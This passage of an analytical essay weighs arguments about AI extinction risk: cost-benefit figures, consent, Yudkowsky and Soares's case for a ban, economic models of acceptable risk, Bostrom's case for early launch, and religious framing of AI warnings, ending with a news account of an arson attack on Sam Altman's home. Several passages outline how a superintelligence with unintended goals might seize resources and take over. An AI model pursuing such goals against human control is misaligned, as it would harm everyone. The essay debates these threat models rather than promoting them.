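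The case for longtermism also depends heavily on the warnings about AI being correct, because many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the danger could therefore make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

### Whose values go into the calculation

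In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the values behind the large numbers. They argue that the study of existential risk has relied on a mixture of values that few people share: utilitarianism, longtermism and hopes for a technologically enhanced humanity. Someone with these values may think that never colonizing space would be a catastrophe, and may be willing to take risks on everyone's behalf to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp want the field to include a wider range of values and make decisions more democratically.

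The objection that utilitarianism is unpopular has little force against the figure of 800 million, which counts only living people. An unpopular moral view can be correct, and people can oppose human extinction without being utilitarians. The objection is much stronger against a government that taxes its citizens for the sake of 10¹⁶ hypothetical people, since most of those citizens never agreed that such people should count.

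Although Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, they accept much of this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They say the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which a democracy can't demand. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis still justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

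When US agencies assess rules on road safety or air pollution, they typically value preventing a death at around $10 million or more. There are roughly 335 million Americans, so reducing the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 335,000 of them in expectation, which is worth more than $3 trillion. The US government could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a reduction and the benefits would still far exceed the cost, even without counting foreigners or future generations.

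This is probably the best expected-value argument for spending on AI safety, because it uses a standard that governments already apply. It still depends on an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk, and it doesn't show that governments should slow AI down. A cost-benefit analysis of a pause has to include the benefits people would lose by waiting, which could also be very large.

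### Risks that nobody may impose

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the idea that large enough benefits make such a gamble acceptable. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest family members as a bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, but any sane passenger would decline because there is a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

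Someone who multiplies the odds by the stakes would also decline the jump in this example. By accepting a 1 percent chance of death, a passenger with 40 years left to live would gain five minutes but lose about five months of life expectancy. The example would be a better test if a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were on the other side of the bridge. Many people would then want the driver to jump, and the hard question would be whether the driver may decide this for everyone in the car without asking.

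Häggström's main concern is consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. But this standard is closer to democracy than to informed consent in medicine, where a majority of other patients can't consent on your behalf. A rule that protects each person's rights would have to be stricter, and it would still leave out small children and people who haven't been born.

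A complete ban on imposing risks would also forbid much of ordinary life, including driving, which exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without their consent. People who want a special limit for AI have good reasons to make it strict, because the harm would be irreversible, nobody could opt out, and much of the profit might go to a few companies, whereas pedestrians benefit from cars too. But these reasons don't justify a limit of zero. If a 1 percent risk is too much and one in a billion is acceptable, the limit lies in between, and a government would still need an estimate of the risk to apply it.

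When people say that even a 1 percent risk is too much, they often mean it is too much for a company to impose for its own benefit. This could be true even if the expected benefits to humanity exceeded the expected harm. But this objection doesn't settle what a government should do if its citizens wanted to take the risk.

Pausing AI development, like launching a dangerous system, affects people who haven't agreed to it. Someone dying of cancer might have lived if AI had produced a cure a few years sooner. A defender of a pause can reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them, so launching a dangerous system requires consent and waiting doesn't. Someone who thinks all preventable deaths are equally bad will reject this distinction and find it much harder to justify a pause on grounds of consent.

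### Arguing from near-certainty

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was too little and didn't sign. In an essay for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He called this "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote possibility.

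Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike, and should prioritize preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange. After some readers took this as a call for violence, he explained that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, not individuals acting on their own.

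The demand depends on the odds of disaster being high, although it makes no difference whether they are 97 or 99 percent. Suppose that a policy of airstrikes reduces the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth of its current value, but raises the chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity by five percentage points. The added risk of war means 200 million more expected deaths. The policy saves more lives than that only if the risk from AI is above 25 percent. On these made-up figures, Yudkowsky should support the policy and someone who agrees with Hinton's 10 percent should oppose it, even if they care equally about extinction.

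Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). To explain how training can produce unintended goals, they compare it to evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, but people now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain none. They argue that a superintelligence with unintended goals would want resources that people need and would be able to take them, and that humanity wouldn't get a second try.

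Yudkowsky and Soares give no detailed odds in their book. They argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. Their example is an ice cube in hot water, which is bound to melt although nobody can say where each molecule will go. The AI Futures Project makes the same point with a comparison to chess.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI and research into better AI algorithms worldwide. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. However, Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

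Some of the most useful criticism came from reviewers who also worry about AI. Clara Collier, in the magazine Asterisk, objected that the claim that we get only one try depends on AI becoming vastly more powerful in a sudden leap, which Yudkowsky used to argue for at length and the book mostly takes for granted. If AI improves gradually, people might learn from the failures of weaker systems. The philosopher William MacAskill also thought the book relied too much on a sudden leap. He found the comparison with evolution weak because developers, unlike evolution, can examine a system, test it for bad behavior and retrain it. He added that an AI whose goals differ somewhat from ours doesn't necessarily want to take over.

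These objections weaken a near-certain conclusion more than they would weaken an estimate of 10 or 20 percent. If an argument has five steps and a reader gives each a 90 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of only 59 percent. For the conclusion to reach 95 percent, the reader would have to give each step about 99 percent, and few readers will be that sure of even one claim about a machine nobody has built.

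Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that disaster doesn't depend on a single chain of events, because there are many ways to get AI's goals wrong and very few ways to get them right. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner call this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark about unhappy families. It is a good reason to expect difficulty if developers had to specify humanity's goals perfectly on the first attempt, but the critics dispute that they have to.

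### How much risk economic models accept

If everyone agreed on the odds, whether to build superintelligence would depend on what people would gain if it went well. Economic models are helpful here because their assumptions are explicit. The acceptable risk in these models ranges from almost none to near-certain death.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and Bostrom build on work by the economist Charles Jones, whose paper *The A.I. Dilemma* appeared in 2024. Jones, Growiec and Prettner assume that AI makes people richer, while Bostrom assumes it makes them live longer.

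| Model | Main assumption | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Risk aversion of 1 | About 33%, spread over 40 years |
| Jones | Risk aversion of 2 | About 4%, spread over four to five years |
| Growiec and Prettner | Risk aversion of 1 | 45%, immediate |
| Growiec and Prettner | Risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28%, immediate |
| Growiec and Prettner | Risk aversion of 2 | About 0.001%, immediate |
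| Bostrom | Success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | 97%, immediate |
| Bostrom | Success raises it from 40 to 60 years | 33%, immediate |

Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

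In Jones's example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. People can switch it off whenever they like and keep what they have gained. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, since the gain is ten times as large as the risk. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With a risk aversion of 1, it reaches ten after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and have taken a cumulative one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it reaches ten in less than five years.

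Growiec and Prettner consider a single gamble. If AI doesn't take over, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If AI takes over and shares humanity's goals, consumption grows by about 30 percent a year, but if it doesn't share them, everyone dies at once. Assuming a 3 percent discount rate and their preferred risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, they conclude that a benevolent planner should refuse the gamble unless the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

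That figure depends heavily on how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people in the model therefore already have more than 99 percent of the well-being that wealth could give them, so extra wealth from AI would add almost nothing. If present consumption is instead 100 times the survival level, the acceptable risk rises to about 6 percent, which is about 20 times their result but still below many published estimates of p(doom).

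The discount rate is a moral choice too. At 3 percent a year, well-being a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as well-being today. With a risk aversion of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity if it came at least 42 years after the AI took over. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would require at least 196 years. Someone who thinks all generations matter equally would accept neither outcome.

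Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI. Even with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. At 30 percent growth, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years, so this is less extreme than it sounds. They infer that the world spends far too little on AI safety, which seems right given how small current spending is.

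They go too far when they add that even Yann LeCun's very low estimate would justify spending at least 10 percent of consumption. Their calculation uses a 1 percent chance that an AI that has taken control has the wrong goals, and another 1 percent chance that its goals go wrong later. But it leaves out the chance that AI takes control in the first place, which is only 0.5 percent in the scenario they use to illustrate LeCun's view.

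### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Bostrom's 2013 calculation is one of the classic arguments for putting safety first, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. In it, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence could cure aging, waiting for it to become safer would also lead to deaths.

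In his simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. People have an average of 40 years left without it. If they survive a launch, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that everyone dies at launch, launching gives a higher life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

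Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a risk of 97 percent, because people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In the rest of the paper, he looks for the best time to launch, which in most of his scenarios is a few months or years after the technology is ready. A short wait is best if safety research progresses very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He suggests moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment, since researchers could learn much more from the real system than from weaker ones. The pause would be longer if tests kept failing.

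Discounting also greatly lowers the acceptable risk here. If people care 3 percent less about each year than about the one before, 1,400 years of life is worth less than twice as much as 40. A rough calculation then puts the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never at about 44 percent, less than half of Bostrom's 97 percent.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so that they live for another 40 years on average. But 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the population, because most people are still far from old age. If the risk at launch is 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch is within a year using Bostrom's death rate, but nearly a decade away using a rate closer to the real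 one. The argument for a short delay is therefore weaker than his tables suggest, even for someone who shares his values.

The most important assumption is that only people alive today count, a person-affecting view that Bostrom explicitly adopts for this paper. If future generations count as well, a long delay does little harm compared with losing them, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that such a delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. The same odds can therefore support either waiting or hurrying, depending on who counts. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, already lists the person-affecting view as a reason to favor speed.

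Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the resulting policy reckless. He accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed while still being able to say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison to argue for going faster, then fall back on the narrow technical result when challenged. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be part of a more complicated view and is worth studying separately. In a foreword to the online version of the paper, he wrote that he had set aside the analysis that includes future generations, and that it "might never get done".

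Häggström also thinks that most people's preferences are nothing like those in the model. He expects that few would accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Many people also care about their grandchildren's children, or about humanity continuing after they die. Häggström is 58 and would gain more than most from an early launch, but he still opposes one. Bostrom does recognize that people's interests differ, and notes that those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than those who are young and comfortable.

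The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient decides about their own body, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would rather accept the risks of living without it. Häggström points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

### The duty to build and the race to stay ahead

Some accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, have made the moral case for speed in much stronger terms. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". In an essay earlier that year, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called developing AI a moral obligation and described the idea that it would decide to kill humanity as a category error.

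Like Yudkowsky, Andreessen appeals to the lives people could save and treats the other side's policy as deadly, but the two differ on the odds of extinction. If the risk is practically zero, a delay lets people die without making anyone safer. But even if AI could prevent every death in the world, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths, about 0.8 percent of the people alive. If that delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save more people than that on average. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on his being almost sure that AI won't kill everyone, or that waiting wouldn't make it any safer.

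The heads of the leading AI companies can't argue this way, because they have said that the danger is real, yet they keep building AI. Anthropic's explanation is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to lead than for others to.

This argument can be sound even at a high p(doom). Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10 percent if a careful one does. If somebody is bound to build it, the careful company halves the risk by winning. But suppose governments might agree to stop everyone, and the careful company's participation in the race would prevent such an agreement. If the agreement had a 50 percent chance of succeeding without the company, staying out would also leave a 10 percent risk. If the chance were higher, joining would increase the risk.

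The argument therefore depends on how likely a ban is and how much the company affects that likelihood. These are political judgments, and p(doom) doesn't include them. Companies also have a financial interest in believing that a ban is hopeless, and each can regard itself as the careful one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, describes a collective action problem among developers who worry about catastrophe. Each might prefer that everyone stop, but gains little by stopping alone. If others obeyed a treaty, a developer would no longer have that excuse for racing.

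Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and chief executives will decide whether to take the gamble, and that their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. Better safety techniques may not help in that case, because a company that had been holding back might use them as a reason to launch while the risk to everyone else was still too high.

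## Religious and sacred language about AI

People who dismiss warnings about AI often call them religious. They may mean that the warnings contain religious words, that the warnings follow the plot of ancient stories about the end of the world, or that the people who believe them have in effect formed a religion. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others, and a warning could be correct even if all three were true.

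### Religious words

Several prominent people in technology have described AI in religious terms. AP (2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton saying that AI "really is godlike" and Sam Altman calling OpenAI's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky". The investor Peter Thiel has argued that AI could help bring about the Antichrist. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines, eventually said yes when asked whether he considered AI his religion.

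Much of the religious language about AI comes from critics and reporters. Max Tegmark, who wants AI companies to slow down, accuses them of a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". The AP compares Geoffrey Hinton to "a modern-day prophet". Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh's *Prophetic memory* (2026) cites the anthropologist Beth Singler's remark that "religious language runs wild" both among AI's promoters and in media reports about them. A count of religious words in news coverage would therefore partly measure how journalists write.

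Religious language may also have little religious meaning for the person who uses it. Hinton thinks that religion "will be in trouble" if people create other thinking beings, so he was presumably describing how powerful AI could become rather than worshipping it.

### The plot of an apocalypse

Apocalypticism is a world view in which a revealed, imminent crisis ends the present order and begins a new one. The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for revelation. For ancient Jews and Christians living under persecution, the apocalypse was good news, because they believed God was about to replace a wicked world with a better one.

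In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements of the apocalyptic world view that also appear in popular books about robots. People who hold this view feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it.

Geraci wrote mostly about optimists. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would soon be far more intelligent than people, and that people would then copy their minds into computers and live forever. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) shows that this closely follows the ancient apocalyptic story, with the mortal body in place of sin and evolution in place of God. Moravec and Kurzweil also expected future computers to simulate the dead so accurately that the copies would be as good as the originals.

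Geraci thought these predictions had become influential enough that the public should discuss their religious side openly, though he did not claim they were false. Thirty percent of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed had read at least one book of this kind. A 2007 report by a US congressional committee also discussed the singularity.

Geraci also compared the United States with Japan, where Shinto priests held rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. In this tradition, a robot can belong to the sacred world that already exists, and people don't have to leave their bodies to reach it. The contrast supports Geraci's view that a culture's religious background affects what people hope machines will bring, although Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Geraci has since compared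 the United States with India in a book excerpted in ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*.

Warnings of extinction fit the ancient plot much less well than Kurzweil's hopes do.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit the mind and then die | Companies are building AI that nobody can control |
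| What causes the change | God's plan | Evolution and faster computers | Decisions by companies and governments |
| Whether people can stop it | No | No | Yes, with a treaty |
| What comes afterwards | A perfect kingdom | Immortal minds in a virtual world | Nothing, for humans |

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan argues that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by rewarding the good, while extinction ends that order because the physical universe carries on without anyone in it to care about good and evil. Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, considers it a modern idea for this reason.

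Some people who worry about AI hold beliefs closer to the older religious story of a brief crisis followed by paradise. A longtermist, for example, may expect superintelligence either to kill everyone or to end all other dangers, and may think a vast and happy future will follow if humanity survives. But a person can fear extinction without expecting paradise.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds a closer match with six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when human survival is in doubt, a rescue, and a utopia. To fill all six, Thelot has to combine people who disagree with each other, taking the promise of escape from the body from Kurzweil and the fear of extinction from Yudkowsky. Thelot also describes the catastrophe as "necessary for the arrival of paradise", whereas Yudkowsky wants to prevent it.

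Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids are a real danger, so a warning can have several of these stages and still be true.

The closest thing to a religious story in the debate about AI may be Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. He imagined a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help build it. Singler has compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which made the idea famous.

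### Yudkowsky, Harari and Altman as prophets

Lagerkvist and her colleagues, who come from media studies, biblical studies and philosophy, compare people who speak about AI to the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. They argue that these speakers unknowingly re-enact a pattern of speech inherited from the Bible, which they call prophetic memory. They use close reading to compare statements about AI with the biblical tradition and explain what the resemblance does for the speaker.

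Comparing warnings about AI with scripture works best for the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In his book *Nexus*, he warns that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" and leave the universe in utter darkness. The prophet Jeremiah, foreseeing disaster, looked "to the heavens, and they had no light". Both passages reverse the creation story in Genesis, which begins with God making light. Readers who know that story may find Harari's warning more chilling.

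The other examples are weaker. Yudkowsky told The Guardian that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", which is alarming but still a forecast. The reporter added the phrase "machine-wrought end of all things" and the comparison to the *Terminator* films. Lagerkvist and colleagues do acknowledge that Yudkowsky and the reporter created the story together.

Altman's example comes from a 2022 interview about business opportunities, in which he guessed that the language models "we'll see in the coming years" would seriously challenge Google's search engine. Lagerkvist and her colleagues consider phrases like "we will see" prophetic, partly because two Hebrew titles for a prophet come from verbs meaning "to see". They admit that such phrases can sound commonplace but argue that the speaker matters, because people treat Altman as a seer. But executives in every industry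 talk about what we will see in the coming years, so the evidence is Altman's reputation, and his choice of words adds almost nothing.

Harari denies being a prophet, but Lagerkvist and her colleagues answer that the prophet Amos did too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it are both signs of prophecy, nothing Harari says can count against the theory.

Lagerkvist and her colleagues searched for material that combined AI with doomsday scenarios and end times, and for texts that illustrated the rhetoric they wanted to study. They say they weren't trying to be comprehensive. Their article can therefore show that the parallels exist, but not how common they are, or whether people in AI talk this way more than epidemiologists or central bankers do. One way to test this would be to mix Altman's predictions with those of oil executives, remove the names, and ask biblical scholars to identify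 the prophetic ones.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares AI researchers with evangelical Christians and climate scientists. It argues that implicit religious narratives led Toby Ord to overemphasize AI relative to climate change. That could be right, but a critic would still have to show which part of Ord's reasoning those narratives distorted.

Most AI warnings resemble biblical prophecy more than apocalypse. Lagerkvist and her colleagues point out that a prophet's presence was a reason for hope, since it meant that people might still avert the disaster. In the Book of Jonah, Nineveh heeds the warning and survives, and Jonah is angry that his prediction didn't come true. Forecasters who hope that governments will slow AI down could also see their predictions fail because governments heeded their warnings.

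### The case for a secular religion

The philosopher Émile Torres argues that the movement around advanced AI is a "secular religion". In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, is central to the group. Several of the others are later versions of this hope, while effective altruists try to work out by careful reasoning how to do the most good.

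According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres thinks the bundle offers immortality, a paradise without suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens". Freezing a body in the hope of later revival adds a kind of resurrection. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, then became a transhumanist, and now identifies as an "ardent apostate" from the movement. This history gives Torres firsthand knowledge of both evangelical Christianity and transhumanism, but also a personal reason to see similarities between them.

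The thesis covers both accelerationists and the people they call doomers. Torres describes their dispute as a family quarrel, or a "clash of eschatologies" (rival beliefs about how history ends). In this view, both sides want humanity's successors to spread through space, and they differ mainly on whether society is ready for superintelligence now. There are also personal connections. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people at OpenAI interested in AGI, and several of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism.

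Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that the two sides fundamentally disagree about how much AI will change the world. Brennan says Andreessen expects it to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal. Brennan does grant that the groups have a lot in common, and compares them to Lutherans, who most dislike "a different kind of Lutheran". The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical" and says it ignores much of the history of AI.

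Whether Torres is right depends largely on what counts as a religion. Geraci uses a broad definition from the historian David Chidester, who considers religion a way of working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily meets this definition, but a lot of science fiction and some arguments about animal rights would too.

A narrower definition might require a community with shared texts, rituals and obligations. Parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities come fairly close. They have founding essays, regular gatherings and a specialized vocabulary. Thousands of effective altruists have also pledged to give away a tenth of their income, as many churches ask of their members. Brennan has been to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct", which sounds more like a religious schism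 than a professional disagreement.

Torres's account could explain how the idea that AI might be catastrophic spread in Silicon Valley without explaining why people outside that community find it plausible. Hinton and Bengio came to their views after long careers in mainstream computer science. AI Impacts chose researchers for its surveys based on where they had published, and many of them still saw a real chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

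Adam Becker gives a different reason for grouping the two sides together. He argues in The Atlantic that people who predict superintelligence will destroy humanity serve the same interests as those who expect it to solve every problem, according to another Religion News Service article. Warnings can make a company's product sound powerful, but who benefits from them is a separate question from whether the movement is a religion. Becker's argument also fits a chief executive who warns about the product while building it much better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants to ban it.

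Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, criticizes Torres for using "secular religion" as an accusation. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*, she writes that the phrase is "not a gotcha but a guidepost" to where people have placed their hopes for a better future. Her historical example is Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" and openly wanted it to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He used the comparison to religion to recommend eugenics. Van Geuns thinks scholars who only try to rescue believers from a delusion will miss what attracts believers to it.

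### What a resemblance can show

Warnings about AI can resemble older prophecies and still matter for policy. Thelot concludes from the parallels that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and values them mostly for what they reveal about very old fears. But stories about great floods are also thousands of years old and often religious, and a town beside a river still needs to know whether its dam is sound.

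Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, accepts that arguments about AI echo religious ideas, and he finds these echoes on both sides of the debate. Medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished between what God has chosen to do and everything an all-powerful God could do. Moynihan compares this to the difference between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He compares accelerationists to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who tried to become divine by rejecting all moral restraint.

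To decide what these echoes imply, he draws on a debate between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was a secular form of Christian belief about the end of history. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had developed the idea from their own accumulating discoveries, after the expected end of the world failed to arrive. But Blumenberg thought Christianity had left them wanting to know where history is going, and that they extended the idea of progress to answer that question, which it could not do.

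Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening with AI. The fear of extinction can be reasonable, but the expectation that an aligned superintelligence would settle all of humanity's questions for good is probably left over from religion. This distinction is more useful than Thelot's conclusion because it lets a reader reject one part of an argument and keep the rest.

A resemblance to religion is evidence against a warning only if false warnings have that resemblance more often than true ones. Any true warning of human extinction will describe a terrible disaster and urge people to change course, so those features can't distinguish true warnings from false ones. It would be more suspicious if a forecaster claimed certainty from a source that nobody else could check, or treated every event, even a failed prediction, as confirmation.

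Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date. They are weaker evidence about AI, because most were religious claims and none depended on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Moynihan points out that opponents of climate science also call its researchers fanatics. If resembling religion were enough to dismiss a warning, warnings about climate change could be dismissed too.

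### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

A claim can treat something as sacred without using religious words. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has also studied how people react when someone puts a price on a sacred value. He uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging a sacred value for money, and "tragic trade-off" for choosing between two sacred values.

In an experiment published in 2000, Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Other participants read that he could save only one of two boys. People thought better of the administrator for deliberating a long time when he was choosing between two boys, but worse of him when he was choosing between a boy and money, even if he ended up saving the boy.

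In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied what they called protected values. They asked people about acts such as wiping out species by destroying forests, and found that many opposed these acts no matter how great the benefits. These people also tended to say that doing a little harm was as bad as doing a lot. But in 2000, Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often gave up this absolute position when they had to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit.

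None of these experiments was about AI, but they suggest how to recognize a sacred claim. The speaker refuses to trade, is offended at being asked to, and doesn't care about quantities.

In his 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that everyone will die, "including children who did not choose this". "Everyone" already includes children, but mentioning them emphasizes the victims' innocence and makes it shameful to weigh their deaths against a company's profits. In that respect the phrase works as a sacred claim. Yudkowsky refuses to trade children's lives for money, as almost everyone would, but in the same essay he was willing to accept a higher risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction, which is a tragic trade-off between some lives and others. Andreessen also appeals to "our children" when he describes a duty to build AI, so the appeal doesn't favor either policy without an estimate of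 the odds.

Humanity's potential is sacred in a much weaker sense, if at all. Bostrom's 2013 calculation turned it into a number of future lives, which would offend someone who held it sacred in Tetlock's sense. The number is so large that it outweighs nearly everything else, so the calculation can have a practical result similar to that of refusing to calculate.

Harari's "light of consciousness" is the hardest of the three to weigh against benefits. Lives can be counted, but his image allows only light or darkness, so it gives no way to compare a slightly higher risk with a large benefit. Still, Harari says only that darkness could follow if people mishandle AI, and he uses the sacred image without refusing any particular trade. The statement that even a 1 percent risk is too much, whatever the benefits, is much closer to a sacred claim, though it has no religious imagery. Baron and Leshner's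 results suggest that many people who say this would accept the trade if the risk were one in a billion.

The hospital experiment may also explain some of the hostility to calculations of acceptable risk. Häggström gave reasons for calling the policy in Bostrom's 2026 paper reckless, so his objection wasn't only a reaction to a broken taboo. But executives have a good reason not to name an acceptable chance of extinction, because they could expect outrage even if the number were very low.

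Accelerationists can avoid the taboo against trading lives for money by talking about cures instead of profits. A choice between safety and a cancer treatment weighs lives against other lives, and Tetlock found that people are more willing to consider a trade-off presented that way. This framing can be a legitimate correction, because faster medical research might save lives, but it can also make a commercial decision sound like a tragic choice between lives.

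### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone set the gate of Altman's San Francisco house on fire with a Molotov cocktail. Security staff put it out and nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They say that within an hour he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene.

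On May 5 he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry sentences of 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered firearm and the use of explosives, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The district attorney called the incident a "targeted attack". His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was having a mental health crisis and had no "desire to harm", and that prosecutors had charged him excessively. His parents also described recent mental health problems. The judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation.

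Court filings say that Daniel Moreno-Gama's writings warned of "impending extinction" from AI. Prosecutors say that a document he was carrying threatened Altman and encouraged others to attack further targets. Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026) quotes the document's letter to Altman, which told him that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". This phrase alone is weak evidence that religious belief played a part. In a podcast interview in January, Moreno-Gama had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence, according to Religion News Service.

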